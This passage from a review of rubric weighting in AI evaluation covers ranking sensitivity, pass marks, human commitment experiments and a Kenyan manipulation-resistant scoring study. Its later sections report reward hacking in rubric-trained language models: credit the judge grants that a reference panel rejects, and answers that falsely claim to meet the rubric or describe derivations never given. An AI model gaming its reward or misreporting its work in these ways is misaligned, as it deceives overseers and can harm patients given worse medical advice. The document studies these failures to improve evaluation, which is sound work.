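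Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, also found that some places in the ranking were stable and others were not. They tested whether eight models switch between reporting expert opinion and stating their own view when a prompt asks for one or the other. The score combines three measures and adds a bonus for consistency. Under every combination they tried, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first, the same four models took the top four places, and tau stayed at 0.857 or above. But Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Gemma-3-27B, which scored 0.782 and 0.781, swap places without the consistency bonus. Gemma comes first if the score counts only how much of an answer states the model's own view.

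The confidence intervals of the top three models overlap heavily, and Liu and Ren decline to name a winner. The weights determined the order of models whose scores were statistically indistinguishable, so declaring a clear winner would have misled readers under any weighting.

The largest shift comes from *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which ranks automated tools for reviewing software code. Its score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision, the share of a tool's comments that are valid, and recall, the share of real problems that the tool finds. A low value on either measure pulls this type of average down sharply. Changing the weights from 0.8 on precision and 0.2 on recall to the reverse moved a tool called CodeRabbit from eighth to first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which compares rank positions and runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.273. Both weightings are defensible,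 since precision matters more to a team that wants few false alarms and recall to one that wants few missed bugs.

### Why the studies disagree

The arithmetic behind the earlier two-model example shows when any two models will swap places under a weighted sum. If an evaluator moves an amount of weight m from criterion i to criterion j, one model's lead in the total falls by

m × (dᵢ − dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the model's lead on criterion i, which is negative if it trails. In the shop simulation, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.042 on business results and trails by 0.080 on reliability. Its overall lead is about 0.013, and every 0.1 of weight moved from business to reliability costs it 0.012. The two swap when reliability reaches a weight of about 0.31, which is why 0.5/0.4/0.1 reversed them.

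*ReFigBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Across twelve weightings, the ranking of ten set-ups stayed close to the default ranking, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95. But the difference between two ways of working with the model MiniMax-M3 changes sign almost exactly at the default weight for editability, so the reported result of no difference depended partly on that weight.

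A ranking is robust to changes in the weights when the gaps in the total are large or when each model's lead is similar on every criterion. Strongly correlated criteria produce similar leads. Two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard have a correlation of 0.96, so moving weight between them changes the ranking very little. Sha and Zhao prove that conflict between criteria limits how closely a total can track both. If two standardised scores have correlation ρ, no total with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2) with both of them. That limit is 0.99 when ρ is 0.96, and 0.42 when ρ is −0.64, the correlation between MATH and a reasoning benchmark within a subset of 188 models. Precision and recall also conflict among code-review tools. The published figures give a correlation of −0.57 for the six tools that rank highest when the two count equally.

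Benchmarks that correlate across all models can still disagree about the strongest ones. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent ways the models differ, on a scale from 1 (all six benchmarks rank them alike) to 6. Their estimate for the full leaderboard is only 1.7, so the weights should have little effect on the ranking. But it falls to 1.4 among fairly strong models and rises to 2.5 among the strongest. The models competing for first place have more varied strengths than those just below them, which probably helps explain why the leader changes so often.

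The number of models matters too, because the scores of four models can easily be far apart, whereas among thousands several will usually score close to the leader. The studies also tried very different ranges of weights. Sha and Zhao's random draws included some that put nearly all the weight on one benchmark, but Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried only two alternatives and never gave business results less than half the weight. An evaluator who picks the alternative weights after seeing the results can make most rankings look robust by trying only small changes, which is a reason to declare the range in advance.

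### Pass marks

Some evaluations also report how often a model passes, and a pass mark set for one weighting doesn't carry over to another. Raghuvanshi and colleagues set theirs by running simple scripted programs through the same shop and placing the mark midway between the scores of the two best honest programs. With weights of 0.5/0.4/0.1, every model's average rises by 0.05 to 0.08, because the models score higher on reliability than on business results. More runs would then pass the old mark, even though the agents had behaved the same way. With business results alone, the averages fall by 0.09 to 0.16.

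The scripted programs' totals would change as well, so the evaluator would have to calculate new pass marks. Raghuvanshi and colleagues left pass rates out of their sensitivity test for this reason. Lau and colleagues face the same problem with their pass mark of 80 per cent, which they chose because it best matched bankers' judgements of which work was nearly ready to send. An evaluator who commits to weights should therefore commit to the pass mark, or to the method for setting it, at the same time.

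### Stated weights and actual influence

The weights also give a poor idea of which criteria decide a ranking. All seven models in the shop simulation scored 1.000 for continuity, so its weight of 0.1 added the same amount to every total and separated nobody. More generally, a criterion's influence depends on how widely the models' scores spread and on how those scores correlate with the others. One measure of influence is the share of the variation in totals that the criterion accounts for:

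share of criterion i = wᵢ × Cov(sᵢ, T) ÷ Var(T)

Here T is the total, Var(T) is its variance across models, and Cov(sᵢ, T) is the covariance, which measures how far the criterion and the total rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1. Applied to the seven models' published averages, the formula gives business results 87 per cent of the influence, reliability 13 per cent and continuity none, compared with stated weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Business scores run from 0.226 to 0.614, a range almost twice as wide as that of the reliability scores.

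Measures with equal weights can differ even more in their influence. Cao and colleagues give each of their nine measures 11 per cent of the total. The table shows the influence of five of them, calculated from the published scores of the 13 models.

| Measure | Range of scores (0 to 1) | Stated weight (per cent) | Share of influence (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right tools | 0.11 to 0.90 | 11 | 21 |
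| Using them in a sensible order | 0.26 to 0.90 | 11 | 19 |
| Correct final answer | 0.29 to 0.60 | 11 | 9 |
| Avoiding duplicate calls | 0.91 to 1.00 | 11 | 1 |
| Taking few steps | 0.55 to 1.00 | 11 | −1 |

The share is negative because some of the weakest models took very few steps. Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall but had a perfect score on both efficiency measures because it hardly used the tools. Choosing the right tools had more than twice the influence of getting the answer right, even though all nine weights were equal.

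Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli made the same point in 2013 about composite indicators, including university league tables. An evaluator who fixes the weights before any models exist can promise how much of one criterion will offset another, but not how much each criterion will influence the ranking, because that depends on the models evaluated. Continuity did not affect the order of the seven leading models, but a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored only 0.52 on it in a separate experiment with different software. Among such models, the same weight of 0.1 could affect the order.

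Adjusting the weights to correct this after the spread of scores is known would be post hoc weighting. A rule fixed in advance could instead rescale each criterion by the spread of the models' scores on it, but each model's score would then depend on its competitors. Liu and Ren scale one of their measures by a high value among the models tested, and they list this as a design flaw because adding one extreme model can change every score.

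### Models built with other weights in mind

Re-scoring applies new weights to finished models. This suits the study of post hoc weighting, but it cannot show which models developers would have built if they had expected those weights. Developers could see that the Open LLM Leaderboard weighted six benchmarks equally. If MATH had counted for half the total, some of them would presumably have trained their models more on mathematics, and the model that leads after re-scoring might not have led.

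The stable rankings have a related limitation because they cover only models that had not been tuned to the 0.7/0.2/0.1 weighting. Raghuvanshi and colleagues told the agents nothing about how they would score the shop, and they keep the evaluation tasks private. If developers later trained models to score well under that weighting, the gaps between models could widen or close, and the ranking might become more or less sensitive to the weights. To find out, researchers have to vary the weights before the work begins and observe what people or training algorithms do differently.

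## Experiments with people on committing to criteria and revealing weights

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on both dangers, though not with AI evaluators or developers. Psychologists have tested whether people change hiring criteria to suit a candidate they already favour, and whether committing to the criteria first prevents this. Economists in Kenya tested what people do when they learn the weights that decide their pay.

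### Redefining the job to fit the candidate

Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) reports three studies in which people judged applicants for jobs associated with one gender. In the best-known study, the job was police chief, and applicants were either streetwise or formally educated. Participants tended to treat whatever strengths a male applicant had as the important ones for the job, and didn't do the same for women. They did not rate men as tougher or better at communicating than women with the same credentials, so in rubric terms they changed the weights and not the scores. The participants who did this most also thought of themselves as especially objective.

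The third study tested a remedy by having some participants commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender. In this group, the discrimination disappeared. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that the shift in criteria helped to cause the discrimination. If the shift had been only an excuse for a decision that participants had already made, they could have found another excuse once the criteria were fixed.

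The result is often cited, but it comes from one condition in one small study, and the effect that committing to criteria was meant to remove has not replicated. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated the first of the three studies with a much larger sample, combining it with material from a 2007 paper by the same pair. Uhlmann helped lead the project, so a hostile team can't explain the outcome. None of the original effects replicated, and several ran the other way. Male participants slightly preferred female candidates, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants had no clear preference. Overall, the candidate's gender did not affect the hiring criteria. Participants who saw themselves as highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women.

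Tierney and colleagues did not re-run the commitment condition. Repeating it with the same materials might not reveal much, because commitment can't remove a bias that participants no longer show. The original study therefore shows how commitment could work, but is weak evidence that it does. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) still lists commitment among interventions that show promise.

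The replication does offer one argument for committing to criteria. Before releasing the results, the team asked 194 researchers to forecast them, and 184 predicted that male participants would favour men. Most of these experts on bias failed to predict its direction. An organisation has to know whom its evaluators favour to correct for their favouritism, but it can fix the criteria in advance without knowing this.

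### Judging a method before seeing its results

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides a better test of commitment, on a different subject. Participants judged scientific studies that compared home care with day care for young children. One study assigned children to the two kinds of care at random, and another matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what each study had found.

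Participants who hadn't committed tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had committed, the link between prior beliefs and ratings of the method disappeared, and they also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Ebersole had preregistered the prediction about commitment, and Tierney and colleagues reproduced the finding when they reanalysed the data. This task is closer to rubric design than the hiring task is, because participants were judging a way of measuring something and only some of them knew what it had shown.

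The reanalysis also looked at people whose beliefs and wishes conflicted because they thought home care was better but used day care or planned to. Their judgements followed their beliefs rather than their wishes. An evaluator with nothing to gain may therefore still reweight a rubric because the result looks wrong.

That reaction can be reasonable. Tierney and colleagues point out that judging new evidence in light of prior beliefs is arguably rational. If a rubric ranks a plainly dangerous model first, the evaluator has learned something about the rubric. Committing to the rubric prevents the evaluator from acting on that lesson, as well as on bias, at least until the next round.

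Ebersole's other experiments suggest that a dated record helps for a simpler reason, which is that people without one lose track of how surprised they should be. People predicted their score on a set of hard anagrams either before or after attempting them. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual score than those who "predicted" afterwards, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more.

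Even fixed criteria leave room for bias in how people apply them. Roy and colleagues had participants admit applicants to an imaginary honour society using four qualifications: two grade averages, an interview score and a recommendation. Each application also included a photograph. The four standardised scores added up to the same total for every stronger applicant and to a lower total for every weaker one, so each decision had a right answer. Earlier experiments with this task had consistently found that people are more lenient towards attractive applicants. Roy and colleagues tested 30 interventions on more than 20,000 people, and only four reduced this discrimination. The most effective ones mostly gave participants a concrete way to concentrate on the relevant criteria, but some very similar instructions worked less well. Similarly, committing to a rubric's weights does not prevent a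 judge from scoring a favoured model generously on each criterion.

### Measuring how easily people can change a score

Ball cites the Kenyan study, a field experiment, in support of scoring rules that account for gaming. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app like the lending apps common in Kenya, which set credit limits according to how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi for about 16 weeks. The app recorded when people called and texted, but not what they said, and paid them each week according to a rule.

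Participants had to accept each week's challenge before they saw it, so they couldn't decline because they disliked the rule. The researchers registered the design, but possibly after they had begun collecting data. The registry entry by Bjorkegren and Blumenstock (2019) is dated 3 September 2019, and an update by Bjorkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gives the trial's start date as 1 July.

The experiment had three stages. In the first, the app paid people a flat amount, which showed how they used their phones when they had no reason to change. A survey collected the facts, such as income, that the rules would later be used to predict.

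In the second stage, the app paid people to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for every text sent, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so they could measure how easy each behaviour was to change. Each extra cent per action produced about 25 more texts a week, but only one more weekend call to someone outside the person's contacts. The researchers also held focus groups to find the easiest ways of changing each behaviour, and discussed such methods with every participant at the start. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to find holes in a computer system.

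To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues used a model much like Frankel and Kartik's, with a separate difficulty, α, for each behaviour. If the rule pays β for each action, a person with gaming ability γ does best to change the behaviour by

d = γβ ÷ α

People's responses to different rates of pay then give estimates of α and γ. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. Complicated statistics, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

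### Setting weights that allow for manipulation

An ordinary regression picks the weights that best predict income from normal phone use. The manipulation-resistant method picks the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. For a single behaviour x, with y as the true value to predict and β₀ as a constant, it minimises the average of

[y − β₀ − β(x + γβ ÷ α)]²

The weight β appears twice because it affects both the score and the behaviour being scored. If a behaviour is impossible to manipulate, α is infinite, so the extra term vanishes and the method reduces to ordinary regression.

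For the third stage, the researchers used both methods to build rules for predicting income, each limited to three behaviours so that participants could understand it.

| Behaviour (per week) | Difficulty of changing it (α) | Ordinary weight (cents per action) | Manipulation-resistant weight (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
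| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

Both rules reward making calls and penalise sending texts, because people with higher incomes called more and texted less. The resistant rule keeps 87 per cent of the weight on calls but only 27 per cent of the weight on outgoing texts. By the formula above, a person with a gaming ability of 1 would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and 3 fewer under the resistant one. (The formula assumes that sending fewer texts is as hard as sending more, which is doubtful for anyone who sends few to begin with.)

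The obvious alternative is to start with ordinary weights and refit them whenever people adapt. In the earlier one-criterion example, refitting settled within a few rounds. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a harder case with three behaviours, chosen to show how badly refitting can go. The ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.27 to nearly 4,000 once people responded. Refitting on all the accumulated data cut it to 626 and then to 8, but needed about a thousand announced rules to approach the 1.94 that the resistant method achieved at the first attempt. Refitting only on the latest data never settled. When the simulated designer overestimated the costs twofold and ignored links between behaviours, the resistant rule's error rose to 10.8, still far below the ordinary rule's.

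### Secret and disclosed weights

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about ten dollars) to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Other challenges rewarded looking intelligent or active. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the ordinary or the resistant rule, and to secret or disclosed weights. When the weights were secret, participants learned only the target and the reward. When the weights were disclosed, participants also saw how much each behaviour was worth and could use a calculator in the app to see what a change would earn. Nobody who had seen the weights for a target later received a secret challenge for the same target.

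People who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone mostly guessed wrong. They made about 7 fewer calls than usual and sent 14 more texts, which lowered their pay. Those who saw the weights made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged. But the standard errors are about 9 to 16 actions, so none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people respond to a payment for one behaviour than that they respond to a published formula covering three behaviours.

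The researchers then measured how far each rule's payments were from what it should have paid, given the person's true income or other characteristic. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars. For comparison, the average weekly payment was about three dollars.

| Rule | Weights | Error for income | Error for all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Secret | 3.24 | 4.00 |
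| Resistant | Secret | 3.23 | 3.80 |
| Ordinary | Disclosed | 3.87 | 4.93 |
| Resistant | Disclosed | 3.66 | 4.31 |

Across all three targets, disclosing the weights raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. When the weights were disclosed, the resistant rule's error was 13 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from disclosure at no more than 8 per cent by comparing the disclosed resistant rule with the secret ordinary one. This understates the loss, because the resistant rule also had lower error than the ordinary rule when both were secret. Disclosing the resistant rule raised its own error by 13 per cent.

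In the same comparison, not all of the resistant rule's advantage came from resisting manipulation. It beat the ordinary rule by $0.62 when the weights were disclosed, and still beat it by $0.20 when they were secret. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that its smaller weights may have made it less sensitive to quirks in the original data.

The differences are also imprecise. Each of the four pooled figures comes from 216 to 252 weeks of individual participants' data, and each income figure from fewer than 100. Errors under the secret income rules were $0.31 to $0.32 lower than in the unpaid weeks, an improvement that the theory does not predict. This gap is larger than the $0.21 by which the resistant rule beat the ordinary one on income when the weights were disclosed. The income rule was also a poor predictor, since its three behaviours explained about 2 per cent of the variation in income.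 These figures are from April 2020. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), still describes the resistant rules as outperforming.

### From phone users to AI developers

The Kenyan results support the prediction that weights become less informative once disclosed, and they suggest that an evaluator can recover some of the loss by setting the weights with manipulation in mind. They also show that an evaluator can do this before disclosing them, because participants in the second stage were told which behaviours the app could pay for but not how the final rule would weight those behaviours.

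The Kenyan method changed the proportions between weights as well as their size, and only the proportions matter in a rubric. An outgoing text counted 63 per cent as much as a call under the ordinary rule and 20 per cent as much under the resistant one. An evaluator could adjust the relative weights of, say, brevity and accuracy in the same way.

The method doesn't transfer directly because, like Frankel and Kartik's model, it treats every response to the weights as manipulation. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, but some responses to a rubric are real improvements. Björkegren and colleagues exclude such cases, such as a student who prepares for a test by learning the subject. Their method, if applied mechanically to a rubric, would lower the weight on any criterion that is easy to improve, even if the improvement is real. Evaluators of AI models would need to measure both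 how hard it is to raise the score on each criterion and how much of the gain shows up in independent checks that developers cannot train on, such as expert ratings or held-out criteria.

Such measurements would be hard to get for AI models. The Kenyan team could randomise over 1,500 people and use survey answers as the truth. An AI evaluator may have only a dozen developers, none of whom would agree to a randomly chosen rubric, and often no agreed measure of quality. Expert opinion might be a partial substitute. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The manipulation costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, though respondents generally underestimated them. A panel of engineers could similarly estimate how much work it would take to raise the score on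 each criterion without improving the model.

Developers also have far more time, money and expertise than participants who had a week to earn ten dollars. They would probably respond more strongly to published weights and guess secret ones better than the participants who sent extra texts to imitate high earners. Björkegren and colleagues also expected people to find easier ways of changing their scores in the long run, which is why they ran the focus groups. This problem is harder for an evaluator who fixes weights before development starts, because a criterion that today's models can satisfy only through real skill may be easy for the next generation to satisfy without it.

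## Experiments that train language models against fixed weights

Language models allow a more direct test than phone users because developers can train them on the rubric itself. In one of the experiments below, a single training run scored about 150,000 answers and adjusted the model after every batch. In all of these experiments, the researchers set the weights before training and did not change them, so each run shows the effect of training directly on known weights. None of the experiments compares weights chosen early with weights chosen late, so they provide evidence about tuning by the developer but not about post hoc weighting.

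### From rubric to reward

In each round of training on a rubric, the model writes several answers to the same question. A judge marks each answer on every criterion, and the weighted sum of the marks becomes that answer's reward. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the question and adjusts the model to write more answers like the above-average ones. Because only the differences between answers count, a criterion that all of them meet or all of them miss has no effect in that round, however large its weight.

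*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training against fixed rubric weights as a standard method for tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. The method in this form goes back to *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Larger language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For the weighted-sum version, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

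One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents (mEq). Suppose answer A recommends 400 mEq but is otherwise thorough, while answer B is shorter and gives the right dose.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
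| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Missed | Met |
| Explains why to give only part of the full amount at first | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | Met | Missed |
| Cites the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Missed |
| Interprets one of the blood values | 0.3 | Met | Missed |
| Reward (weighted sum ÷ 5.3) | | 0.81 | 0.68 |

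Answer A gets the one thing wrong that the user asked for, and training would still favour it.

The models in *Rubrics as Rewards* improved on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best version, which used implicit aggregation (one overall score from the judge), did up to 31 per cent better than a model trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. But the importance labels contributed little. In a smaller comparison, a model trained without them scored 38.8 per cent, one trained with them scored 37.2 per cent, and one trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weighted sums hard to tune and potentially "brittle".

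### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A model can raise its reward by satisfying the criteria or by persuading the judge that it has. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and reward hacking as growth in the bias. Frankel and Kartik similarly add gaming to true quality.

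In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges with a reference panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They did not use the panel's verdicts for training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent of both.

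Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39 to 65 per cent | Stayed between 15 and 21 per cent |
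| Science | Rose from 63 to 75 per cent | Stayed between 19 and 28 per cent |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the model had newly gained. Such a rate can rise simply because a model runs out of real improvements, but the strong judge's runs were just as long and showed no such trend. The rate counts credit as wrong only if every panel model rejected it, so it probably understates the problem.

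The weak judge's own scores were still at or near their peak when training ended, although the panel's scores had peaked well before. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain between step 200 and step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. A developer who watches only the score on a fixed rubric may therefore train well past the point where answers stop improving.

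Across all four runs, the team sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In about a third of them, the answer met only some of the criterion's several requirements. In another third, the judge inferred something the answer did not say. In the rest, the answer only mentioned a related point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

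Models can also learn to raise their scores by claiming to have met the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a model on science rubrics. The judge gave full marks to one answer that asserted "the response meets the rubric criteria" and described a derivation it never gave. Keyword matching flagged 75 per cent of the model's answers for such claims, and when the researchers told the same judge to ignore them, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

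That model had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the weighted rubric and had instructions to maximise the score. A second model wrote its own answers, and a teacher that also saw the rubric only corrected them word by word. After the same reward training, the matching flagged under 2 per cent of the second model's answers, so access to the rubric was not enough to cause the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first model picked up claims of compliance from its teacher's answers and that the reward then reinforced them.

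### Gains on the rubric, losses off it

A stronger judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained medical model and the one trained with the strong judge. When the panel models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

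Mahmoud and colleagues blame the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90 per cent of the total weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something made up only 9 per cent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of the second kind fell from 52 to 50 per cent. The evidence is a correlation, and they suggest reweighting the criteria as a natural next experiment.

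*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that experiment and several others. The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics with around 30 criteria each, then scored them on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria that HealthBench attaches to each conversation, and developers usually publish this figure. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The models never trained on this second set.

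In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop came early; in a repeat of the runs, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 training steps. The trained model also wrote nearly four times as much. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that a referral not be lost in a long text.

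The training rubrics came from a different collection from the one used to measure coverage. A developer who trains a model on similar rubrics can therefore apparently raise its score even when the test's criteria and weights are sealed, and the model's answers can get worse as the score rises.

### Checking the incentive before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the fall to compensation. In a weighted sum, the reminders and background facts that a model finds easy can make up for a missed decision about urgency. To test for this incentive without training a model, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in the ways that trained models tend to change their answers, and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the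 reward by only 0.9, so an answer could lose that recommendation, name one more item and still score higher. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3, because no criterion forbade it. The changes from the deletion and the needless test are no larger than the judge's ordinary variation, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1.

An evaluator who fixes a rubric early could run the same test before publishing the rubric. The test would take a few thousand calls to a judge and would show which criteria a developer could satisfy with almost no effort. It would serve the same purpose as the second stage of the Kenyan experiment.

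The test is less reliable for predicting how the effects of training will differ between subjects. Its prediction was correct for medicine, where naming an item raised the reward most and appropriateness (measured here with four general criteria) later fell furthest, by 29 points. But naming an item didn't raise the reward in science, and appropriateness still fell there by 11 points. Adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised the reward in every subject, including writing, where training improved appropriateness by 16 points. The researchers don't know why writing was different. Edits modelled on today's answers may also miss shortcuts that later models find.

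### Making criteria hold together

If compensation causes the damage, an evaluator can limit it by grouping criteria that belong together and giving credit for a group only when every criterion in it holds. This is conjunctive aggregation. With K groups, the reward is

R = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + W_K G_K) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Here W₁ is the sum of the weights in group 1, and G₁ is 1 if the answer satisfies all of that group's criteria and 0 otherwise. An answer satisfies a criterion that describes a fault by avoiding the fault.

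In the bicarbonate example, the first four criteria can form a treatment group with a weight of 3.6, and the last three can form an explanation group with a weight of 1.7. Answer A fails the treatment group because of the wrong dose and earns 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32. Answer B passes the treatment group, fails the explanation group and earns 3.6 ÷ 5.3, or 0.68. Under the weighted sum, A won by 0.81 to 0.68. Grouping makes B the winner without changing any criterion, verdict or weight.

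Grouping also changes how much the expected reward rises when the model improves on a given criterion. Suppose the model gets the dose right 10 per cent of the time and the formula 80 per cent of the time, always meets the other two treatment criteria, and succeeds or fails on each independently. Under the weighted sum, raising the success rate on either the dose or the formula by ten percentage points increases the expected reward by 0.019. Under grouping, the same improvement increases it by 0.054 for the dose and 0.007 for the formula, because a correct formula adds to the reward only when the dose is also correct.

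The paper's full method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A language model then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the same weakness with a graph of how criteria depend on one another. Both methods require the evaluator to make decisions that a list of weights doesn't cover.

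### Changing the weights or changing the rule

The most useful part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is its controls, which change one thing at a time. Each figure for a trained model in the table is an average over three runs of the smaller model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
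| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. If all the criteria started with equal weights, this raised the critical criteria's share of the total weight from about 14 per cent to about 38 per cent. Appropriateness did not recover at all. Grouping the same criteria, without changing their wording, raised appropriateness by 9 points, and all three grouped runs scored higher than any of the three runs that used the ordinary sum.

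This was only one reweighting, and a more extreme one might have worked. But changing the weights alone may not be enough. If none of the model's eight answers to a question gets the critical decision right, the critical criterion adds nothing to any of their scores, so tripling its weight leaves the differences between them unchanged and the model keeps learning from the easier criteria.

The result for one added criterion complicates the paper's account, because including it in an ordinary weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping. The criterion rewarded answers that addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The researchers keep it out of their method because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute the problem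 to what the rubrics leave out. Combining the two remedies helped more than either alone, and ProRubric with the extra criterion reached 43.1.

Grouping criteria may also change how they are judged, because the training judge reads all the criteria in a group and returns a single verdict instead of marking each one alone. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did as well as the strict one, which suggests that considering criteria together matters more than the all-or-nothing rule. Strict grading can also hinder training. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, from which a model can learn nothing.

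No version brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Points from one group can still make up for points missing from another, and ProRubric's answers remained three times as long as the untrained model's. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model recovered most of the appropriateness lost under the ordinary sum, but only when it was strong enough to cancel most of the gain in coverage.

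In this experiment, the aggregation rule mattered more than the weights, so an evaluator who commits only to weights leaves the more important choice open. The rule needs its own justification, and so does the grouping, because moving a criterion from one group to another can change the winner, just as changing the weights can. One overall score from the judge did as well as grouping here, but only grouping produces a sum that can be checked, so it is the better candidate for a commitment.

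### How the judge alters the weights

Grouping deals with criteria that differ in difficulty, but criteria also differ in how clearly a judge can tell success from failure, which changes the effect of a weight. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that truly satisfy it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain.

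Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 0.5. On the first, the judge gives 0.95 to answers that satisfy it and 0.05 to those that don't, a gain of 0.9. On the second, which is vaguer, it gives 0.6 and 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Multiplying each weight by its gain gives effective weights of 0.45 and 0.10, so the first criterion counts 4.5 times as much as the second. Replacing the judge would change this ratio.

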